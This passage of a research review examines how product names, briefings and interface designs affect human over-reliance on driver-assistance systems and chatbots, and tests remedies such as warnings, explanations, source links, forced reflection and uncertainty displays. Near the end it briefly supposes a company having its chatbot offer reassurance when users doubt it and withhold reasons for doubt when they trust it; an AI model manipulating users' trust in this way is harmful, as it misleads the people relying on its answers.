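The first three rows show that the ambitious name and briefing increased reliance, but not that they caused over-reliance, because Super Cruise is meant for hands-free driving. The fourth row is closer to a test of over-reliance. The system sounded an alert and handed control back to the driver without advance notice near the end of the road it could handle. More of the AutonoDrive group reacted slowly, but the difference at the four-second limit that Singer and Jenness had chosen in advance could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.22). This is weak evidence that the briefing was harmless, because the analysis included only 76 drivers and the researcher often told slow drivers to take the wheel, which shortened the delays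 that mattered most.

The experiment can't separate the effect of the name from that of the briefing, because each group received both. It also had no group with a neutral description, so the ambitious materials may have raised people's expectations, or the modest ones may have lowered them. After the drive, 42% of the AutonoDrive group thought the name made the system sound more capable than it was, compared with 11% of the DriveAssist group. Recognising an exaggeration may therefore not be enough to resist it, though the drivers who recognised it were not necessarily the ones who overestimated the car.

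### When a briefing led to crashes

A German experiment from 2018, which Singer and Jenness summarise, measured the consequences of trust more directly. Forty people drove a simulated car that could handle a motorway by itself, so they could do something else until they had to take over. Some had read an introduction meant to promote trust in the car, and the others had read one meant to lower it.

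Drivers given the trust-promoting introduction reported more trust, and they spent more time looking at another task and less time watching the road. When both groups had to take over to avoid hitting an obstacle, these drivers took about 1.2 seconds longer on average. Six of them crashed, compared with none in the other group. If the groups were equal in size, a result this lopsided would happen by chance only about 2% of the time.

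This is good evidence that a description can make people rely on a machine in ways that cause accidents. It again lacks a neutral comparison, so the warning may have protected one group more than the praise endangered the other. The crashes also came from inattention, which is closer to an omission error than to believing a chatbot's wrong answer. Li (2025), in *Effect of Reliability, Its Framing and Error Bias on Trust*, likewise found a negative correlation between trust in a vehicle and awareness of the driving situation, although a correlation can't show which caused the other.

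### Praise that backfires

Researchers have also varied how they describe a chatbot while keeping the chatbot the same. In *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* (Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues, 2020), 140 people planned a trip with what they thought was a bot, but trained staff wrote the replies. Some participants first read that the bot was modelled on someone competent, either a "trained professional travel assistant" or a "shrewd travel executive". Others read that it was modelled on a "toddler" or an "inexperienced teenager", and the rest read no description. The staff did not know what each person had read.

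A separate group of 80 people read one of the descriptions and said how likely they were to try the bot, without using it. The table gives average ratings out of 5.

| Rating | Described as less competent | Described as more competent |
|---|---|---|
| Likely to try it (people who never used it) | 1.50 | 2.95 |
| Usability expected before use | 2.41 | 3.10 |
| Usability after use | 4.02 | 3.58 |
| Willing to keep using it | 4.25 | 3.42 |

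Praise attracted people to the bot but made those who used it like it less. Khadpe and colleagues explain this with contrast theory, in which people judge an experience against their expectations. The bot could answer only from a limited database of flights and hotels, so it impressed people who expected a toddler and disappointed some who expected a professional.

A second experiment, which compared five descriptions of a bot, suggests that a company gains nothing by describing its bot slightly more modestly. Willingness to keep using the bot averaged 4.42 when it was described as a toddler, which few companies would do in an advertisement, and 3.35 when it was described as a trained professional. The differences among the professional, recent graduate, young student and middle schooler descriptions could be due to chance.

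These results don't show that exaggeration makes a system's errors less influential. The participants rated how usable the bot was and whether they would use it again, not whether they believed it. They could also see whether a hotel met their requirements. Someone who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar illness may receive a wrong answer that still seems to meet their expectations.

### What people believe without any praise

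The travel experiment also suggests that praise does little to raise people's expectations. Expected usability was almost the same with no description (2.99) as with one that made the bot sound competent (3.10). Unflattering descriptions clearly lowered it.

In *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness*, Pataranutaporn, Liu and Finn (2023) varied what 310 people believed about a mental-health chatbot's motives. Each participant first read that the chatbot cared about its users, that it had no motives, or that it would try to manipulate them. They then spent about half an hour with it to decide whether they would recommend it to a friend. About half used a chatbot based on GPT-3, now a very old model, and the rest used a version of ELIZA.

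MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?* reports that 88% of people who read that a chatbot was caring believed it, compared with 44% of those who read that it was manipulative. People who used GPT-3 rated its trustworthiness at 5.1 out of 7 if they had read that it cared, 4.6 if they had read that it had no motives, and 3.8 if they had read that it was manipulative. Judging from the published averages and approximate group sizes, the gap between the first two ratings could be due to chance. The caring description did seem to raise ratings of the chatbot's mental-health advice, which averaged 4.5, compared with about 3.6 in each of the other groups.

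With ELIZA, the descriptions made no detectable difference, and average ratings of trustworthiness stayed between 1.8 and 2.0. Replacing ELIZA with GPT-3 changed trust much more than any description did. A claim may influence people only when the system is good enough to make it plausible. These results are all ratings, so they don't show whether people who thought the chatbot cared would have accepted more bad advice from it.

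People can expect an AI to help even after reading that it makes things worse. In *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt this one will do*, Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023) asked 64 people to identify letters that flashed on a screen. The researchers told participants that an AI would adjust the pace to their stress during half of the task, but there was no AI. Some participants read that the system had improved earlier users' performance. Others read that it had reduced performance and was "unreliable" and "risky".

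People estimated their scores at about 142 of 200 letters right with the AI and 130 without it, averaged over estimates made before and after the task. The descriptions made no clear difference, and Kloft and colleagues concluded that people's expectations of AI are robust to negative descriptions.

Their data support a more cautious conclusion. On a seven-point scale, people given the negative description rated the AI's overall benefit about half a point lower, with a plausible range from one point lower to no difference. In a follow-up, 90 people read the negative description online, and half of them had to answer questions about it correctly before continuing. The half who were questioned expected the AI to add only about three correct answers out of 200, a gain that could be due to chance, while the others expected it to add 20. Some people therefore seem to have kept their high expectations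 because they hadn't read the description properly. But even those who had to understand it expected to be faster with the AI.

This matters for advertising because a company's realistic choice is usually between praising its product and saying little about it. Anderl and colleagues, for example, removed the brand names and found no detectable difference in how credible answers seemed. But participants who read no praise in an experiment have still heard years of it elsewhere, so one more advertisement might change little even if advertising as a whole has changed a lot. Such results therefore don't show that publicity is harmless.

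### How long does a claim outlast experience?

Whether people stop believing an exaggerated claim once they use the system depends on what happens while they use it. After the motorway drive, the AutonoDrive group was more confident than the DriveAssist group in only three of the eight questions about avoiding a collision, down from all eight. The gap narrowed because the DriveAssist drivers had become more confident in five of the eight situations, after an uneventful drive that gave them no reason to doubt the car. The share of them who wrongly thought the car would slow down for a bend it was approaching too fast also rose, from 27% to 62%. The AutonoDrive drivers' answers showed no detectable change, so there was no sign that they had learned the car's limits.

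Experience corrected beliefs better in a 2013 simulator experiment that Singer and Jenness describe. Its 51 participants used adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a set speed and a safe distance from the one ahead. One group read an accurate description of the system, another read one that left out possible problems, and a third read one that invented extra problems. Over three drives in six weeks, their beliefs moved towards the truth. Trust rose in two of the groups but fell in the one that had not known about the problems, which ended up trusting the system least. An overstated claim can therefore make people trust a system too much at first and later trust it less than if they had read an honest description.

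In a follow-up on real roads, 15 people drove the same route ten times over two months. Their trust changed most in the early drives and settled after the fifth, when they had driven for about three and a half hours in total. But they tended to forget limitations they had read about but never encountered.

Rare failures can therefore leave a false belief intact for a long time. If a system fails in a share p of uses, independently each time, the chance of meeting no failure in n uses is

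(1 − p)^n

If a car's system fails on one trip in 100, about 90% of drivers will have seen no failure after ten trips, and about half will have seen none after 69. A chatbot's users also have to recognise the failure. If 10% of its answers are wrong and a user notices one wrong answer in five, the user notices an error in 2% of answers and needs about 35 answers to have an even chance of noticing one. By then, the user will have received three or four wrong answers on average.

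Some regular users of partially automated cars also over-trust them. IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022) describes a survey of about 600 such users. It found that 53% of Super Cruise users, 42% of Autopilot users and 12% of ProPILOT Assist users were comfortable treating their cars as fully self-driving, although none of the systems could replace a driver.

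If names were the main influence, Autopilot would probably have come first among users, as it did when drivers heard only the names. Super Cruise may have come first because it lets drivers take their hands off the wheel, or because its television commercials showed drivers clapping along to a song. The owners chose their own cars and differed in age and sex, so the survey can't separate the effects of design, marketing and customer differences. Like the telephone survey, it relies on what people said rather than on observations of their driving.

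### From a claim to an accepted error

Kidd and Birhane's argument depends on three steps: a claim raises perceived ability, perceived ability raises trust, and trust makes people accept more errors. The first step has the best experimental support. In experiments that randomly assigned people to see different names or descriptions, the wording changed what they thought a car or a travel bot could do. But most of these comparisons were between praise and discouragement, and there is much less evidence that praise raises expectations above what they would be without it.

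The second step is harder to isolate. The AutonoDrive materials raised both confidence in the car's abilities and trust that it would avoid other vehicles, but they may also have affected trust in other ways, such as through the narrator's enthusiasm. The mental-health experiment changed trust by changing beliefs about motives, which are a separate part of source credibility from expertise. To test this step alone, researchers would have to change how capable a system seems without changing how honest or friendly it seems or how well it performs.

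Most of the evidence that trust changes behaviour is correlational, and the correlations vary widely. In the German simulator experiment, one introduction raised trust and also led to more crashes, but the trust may not have caused them. A driver who has read that a car handles motorways well has less reason to watch the road, whatever they feel about the car.

That experiment comes closest to testing the whole chain, from the description people were given, to their trust, to crashes. None of the experiments described here shows people a company's real advertisement for a chatbot, measures how capable they think the chatbot is and how much they trust it, and then counts how many of its wrong answers they accept. Such a test would need a group that saw no advertisement, and would need to collect the ratings before people saw any answers.

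An experiment testing whether an advertisement makes people accept more errors would need many participants, because the effect shrinks over several steps. Suppose the advertisement raises perceived ability by 0.5 standard deviations, each standard deviation of perceived ability raises trust by 0.6, and each standard deviation of trust raises the acceptance of errors by 0.3. If the advertisement affects acceptance only through these steps, it raises it by 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.09 standard deviations. To have an 80% chance of detecting this effect, researchers would need about 1,900 people in each group, far more than the 40 in the whole simulator experiment. Yet if half of the people who receive a certain wrong answer would accept it anyway, an effect of this size would mean that about 45 more in every thousand accept it.

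## What brings trust closer to actual reliability?

A good remedy for over-trust reduces how often people accept a system's wrong advice, but not how often they accept its right advice. Making people more sceptical in general doesn't achieve this, because they reject more of the right advice too.

The user who gets 60 of 100 yes-or-no questions right alone, with an adviser who gets 80 right, shows how much this can cost. They disagree on 44 questions, and the adviser is right on 32 of them. If a warning makes the user reject a random quarter of the advice in these disagreements, it saves three right answers and loses eight. To raise this user's score, a remedy has to reduce acceptance of wrong advice by more than 2.7 points for every point by which it reduces acceptance of right advice (32 ÷ 12). In general, if the adviser's accuracy is a, the user's is u, and their errors are independent,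 the break-even ratio is

a(1 − u) ÷ u(1 − a)

For the same user, it is 12.7 if the adviser is right 95% of the time, but only 0.67 if the adviser is right half the time. In the second case even indiscriminate doubt helps, so experiments in which half of the advice is wrong can make a remedy look better than it would be in ordinary use. More accurate systems need more selective remedies, yet Ibrahim and colleagues expect their remaining errors to be harder to detect. (A less selective remedy can still be worthwhile if accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one.)

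### Warnings

Chatbots often display a notice that they can make mistakes. In October 2023, 508 German adults read a chatbot's answers about nanoparticles in sunscreen. Some of them also read a notice that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and its information might be poor. The notice had no detectable effect on how trustworthy participants found the chatbot or how credible they found its answers. More than half failed a check on whether they had taken in what they were told about the data, but leaving them out didn't change the result. The answers were all correct, so the experiment can't show whether such a notice helps people reject errors, and any drop in belief would have made people less accurate.

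A more specific warning can make people check more. In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) asked 93 people, mostly psychology students, to choose five of ten applicants for each of two jobs. A dashboard rated the applicants, but for each job it overrated two who lacked an essential qualification and underrated one because it didn't recognise an academic title. Some participants read a warning that similar systems had made errors, with an instruction to check all the relevant information.

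In the first task, the warned participants opened 15 pages of detailed information on average, compared with 8 for those who had read only basic instructions. They did not choose detectably better applicants. They averaged 4.4 correct choices out of five in both tasks, while the others averaged 4.1 and 4.5. The tasks were too easy to leave much room for improvement, so this is only weak evidence that extra checking is useless. The warned participants also rated their decisions more highly (4.3 out of 5, compared with 3.7), although half of the statements in that rating concerned how thoroughly they had checked.

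A third group read that European data-protection law made them responsible for verifying the dashboard's ratings. They felt more responsible but did not check the ratings detectably more. A notice takes seconds to read, but people who act on it also spend time checking ratings that are correct.

### Learning from mistakes

People may learn more from seeing a system fail than from reading that it can fail. Kupfer and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which people trained on simulated process-control tasks with an automated aid that made mistakes. After the training, these people relied on the aid less and checked it more. Kupfer and colleagues suggest that companies could plant errors in a system and point them out to users who miss them. This would take up users' time, and a planted error could do harm if someone acted on it before being corrected. Also, relying less on an aid is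 an improvement only for people who relied on it too much.

Feedback on every answer should work better, because it also shows people when the advice was right. In experiments by Jones and colleagues, a bad record made people less willing to follow an adviser only if they learned the correct answers.

Ordinary users seldom get such feedback. Experimenters can provide it because they know the answers to their questions, but people usually ask a chatbot because they don't know. A patient who follows a chatbot's useless advice may recover anyway and credit the chatbot. A recruiter who rejects an applicant on a program's advice never finds out how well that applicant would have done the job. Srinivasan and Thomason point out that people without feedback may still adjust their trust based on how confident they are in their own decisions, but that confidence can be mistaken. Users do catch errors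 on subjects they know well, but they need the least help with those subjects.

### Explanations and sources

Many researchers hoped that explanations would help people spot bad advice, since the reasons for a wrong answer should be less convincing. Much of the research has instead tested whether explanations raise trust. *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) combined 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.19 between how explainable a system was and how much people trusted it, which means explainability accounted for about 4% of the variation in trust. Even a strong correlation would not show that explanations help, because more trust is an improvement only if the system is reliable enough to justify it.

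In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) measured people's decisions as they judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from a law-school admission test. The AI was roughly as accurate as the participants. Some participants saw its recommendation and its confidence, and others also saw an explanation, such as highlighted words that supported the recommendation. Each group had about 100 people.

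On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time. Those who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence were right 89% of the time, and those who also saw the highlighted words were right 88% of the time. Explanations tended to make people accept the AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong, so the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. On the book reviews, however, when the AI was wrong, people who saw an explanation did about 5% better than people who saw only its recommendation and confidence. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the AI's mistakes on these reviews were obvious enough to teach people to rely on it less. Everyone learned the right answer after each question, but on the other two tasks explanations still made wrong advice more persuasive.

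Language models usually explain their answers without being asked, and these explanations have a similar effect. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people difficult questions along with answers from a fictional model called Theta. Adding an explanation made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Adding links to sources, unlike most other remedies, made them rely more on right answers and less on wrong ones, though it increased reliance on right answers by less than an explanation did.

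Links to sources can help only if they lead to accurate material. Kim and colleagues cite an evaluation in which AI search engines often gave inaccurate sources, and an experiment in which people rarely clicked on the links. Reading sources also takes time and doesn't always help, as Yazan and colleagues found with questions that had confusing search results.

Participants also relied less on a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself. Only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions, and these had arisen naturally, so something else about those three questions may explain the result. If the effect is real, people could lose this clue as models' explanations become more consistent, even if their answers become no more accurate.

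### Making people think first

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, argued that people rarely examine each of an AI's explanations and instead form a general impression of its competence. They tested three designs meant to force more thought. In one, people made their own decision before seeing the AI's advice and could then revise it. In another, people saw the advice only if they clicked a button. In the third, people waited 30 seconds for it.

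The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, and chose a replacement. The AI misidentified the ingredient in a quarter of the meals. The table shows how well people picked the ingredient. It combines the three forcing designs because they did not differ detectably.

| Result | No AI | AI advice shown at once | AI advice with forced thinking |
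|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Picked the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

When the AI's advice was wrong, forced thinking raised accuracy from 8% to 27%, a little under half of the way to the 49% that people reached without AI. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, so this gain should have raised overall accuracy by almost five points, but it rose by only one. People therefore seem to have done worse when the AI was right. The published averages imply that they picked the right ingredient in about 67% of those meals, compared with 72% when they saw the advice immediately. This estimate is rough, but it suggests that the designs made people more sceptical of all advice instead of helping them recognise bad advice.

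People also found the forcing designs more complex, and those who did better when the AI was wrong tended to trust and like the system less. A company that chose the design users preferred might therefore choose the one that misled them more. The forcing designs may also help some people more than others. Among people who enjoy effortful thinking, the share who chose both the right ingredient and the best replacement when the AI was wrong rose from 2% to 11%. Among the others it rose from 3% to 6%, which could be due to chance. When only the choice of ingredient was counted, both groups improved by similar amounts.

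How much waiting it takes to prevent one error depends heavily on how often the system is wrong. Suppose a 30-second wait reduces acceptance of wrong answers by 16 percentage points, as the three designs did on average. Over 100 answers, the user waits 50 minutes. If 25 of the answers are wrong, the wait prevents four errors, which is 12.5 minutes of waiting per error. If only two are wrong, it prevents about a third of an error, which is more than two and a half hours per error.

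Participants already decided first in most of the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, so the over-reliance in those experiments occurred despite this remedy. Deciding first also does little for someone who has no answer of their own.

### Showing how sure the model is

The wording of an answer can change how many people rely on it. In a test described in *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on none of the answers that began "I'm not completely sure, maybe it's", 68% of those that began "I'm fairly sure it's", and 96% of those that began "I am certain it's". The percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 responses for each phrase. Hedging brings trust closer to reliability only if the model hedges when its answers are more likely to be wrong.

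Small differences in wording may matter too. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) cites an experiment, published by Sunnie Kim and others in 2024, in which the phrase "I'm not sure, but..." made people rely less on a model when it was wrong. An impersonal statement of uncertainty was less effective.

Villavicencio and colleagues tested whether more detailed displays of uncertainty help. They gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, and half of the answers were wrong. One group saw no information about uncertainty, and another saw a single uncertainty score for the whole answer. A third saw a diagram with a score for each step of the argument, and a fourth saw the answer with its uncertain words shaded red.

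None of the displays reliably improved accuracy. People who saw the shaded words agreed with the model more often than those who saw no uncertainty. The single score and the diagram lowered people's confidence in their own answers without making them agree with the model more. The diagram was intended to encourage caution, but it partly replaced independent checking, as people who saw it were less likely to search the web or open the links provided. The amount of detail alone may not explain these differences, because the displays also differed in appearance and in how uncertainty was calculated.

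One weakness of the shading is that it was based on the probability the model gave each word, which can be low simply because a synonym would have fitted equally well. A reader who sees one or two pale red words in an otherwise white paragraph may conclude that the rest is safe.

In the review tasks of Bansal and colleagues, the AI was right more often when it was more confident. It was wrong on seven of the 25 reviews where it was less confident, and on one of the other 25. But everyone who had the AI's help also saw its confidence, so the experiment can't show how much effect the score had. In the meal experiment, telling people when the AI was uncertain made no detectable difference.

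Developers also have a commercial reason to keep their models from expressing doubt. Ibrahim and colleagues note that people who rate answers for training often prefer those that sound confident, whether or not they are correct. Training a model to hedge more may therefore make it more honest but less popular.

### Changing the help as trust changes

Most of these remedies are the same for every user at every moment. Srinivasan and Thomason tried intervening only when a person's trust was very high or very low. As in their first experiment, graduates and doctors rated their trust in an AI from 0 to 10 after each question, but this time the rating determined what the AI did on the next question.

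| Latest trust rating | What the AI added to its next answer | Result at those moments |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Three or four sentences supporting its answer, and a 15-second wait | People rejected less right advice (a fall of 13–31%) |
| 9 or 10 | One or two reasons why its answer might be wrong | People accepted less wrong advice (a fall of 10–23%) |
| 0 to 4 | A message for 10 seconds that the AI was thinking | No clear improvement |
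| 9 or 10 | A 10-second pause before the person could decide | People accepted less wrong advice |

The researchers measured "total inappropriate reliance" as the share of wrong advice that people accepted plus the share of right advice that they rejected. Someone who accepts 40% of the wrong advice and rejects 50% of the right advice scores 90%. The largest reduction, 38%, came from giving supporting explanations when trust was low, so it mostly concerns people who trusted the AI too little. Giving reasons against the AI's answer when trust was high is more relevant to over-trust. This raised the accuracy of final decisions by 8–20% and reduced total inappropriate reliance by 19–36%, so people did not simply exchange one kind of mistake for the other.

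Showing the same kind of explanation on every question worked less well. Always showing supporting explanations made the doctors less accurate, and always showing counter-explanations made people do worse when their trust was high and the AI was overconfident. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that people pay less attention to counter-explanations that always appear. If so, a remedy such as the standard notice under a chatbot's text box may lose some of its effect when a company applies it to every answer.

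In a final experiment, 60 people answered science questions with a real language model, Llama 3.1 8B, which is small and now old. Half of them received the adaptive explanations. When their trust was high, this half accepted 42% of the wrong answers, compared with 56% in the other group. When their trust was low, they rejected 44% of the right answers, compared with 65% in the other group.

These comparisons are less secure than they look. The explanations could also affect later trust ratings, so the people who reported high trust in one group may have differed from those who reported it in the other, even though the researchers assigned everyone at random. Each group was also small, with 20 doctors or 30 other participants.

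Srinivasan and Thomason also acknowledge that high trust is not always over-trust. If an AI is right 98% of the time, a trust rating of 10 may be close to correct, and giving people reasons to doubt its answers will mostly make them doubt right ones. Supporting explanations carry the opposite risk, since they could lead people to dismiss justified doubts about a bad system. A better rule would compare a person's trust with the system's accuracy on that kind of question, but developers often don't know that accuracy.

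A product would also need a measure of how much its user trusted it. Asking after every answer would be tedious, so the researchers tried to infer trust from the AI's recent accuracy, its confidence, and how its answers compared with the user's own. Estimates from their five methods correlated with people's actual trust ratings at only 0.25 to 0.51. None of the methods was good at identifying moments of high or low trust. The best did about as well as a detector that misses half of these moments and is wrong half the times it reports one. Most of the methods also required knowing whether the AI's earlier answers were right, and that information is seldom available in ordinary chatbot use.

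Better estimates of people's trust could also be used to manipulate them, which Srinivasan and Thomason warn against. For example, a company could have its chatbot offer reassuring explanations when a customer starts to doubt it, and leave out reasons for doubt when the customer trusts it completely.
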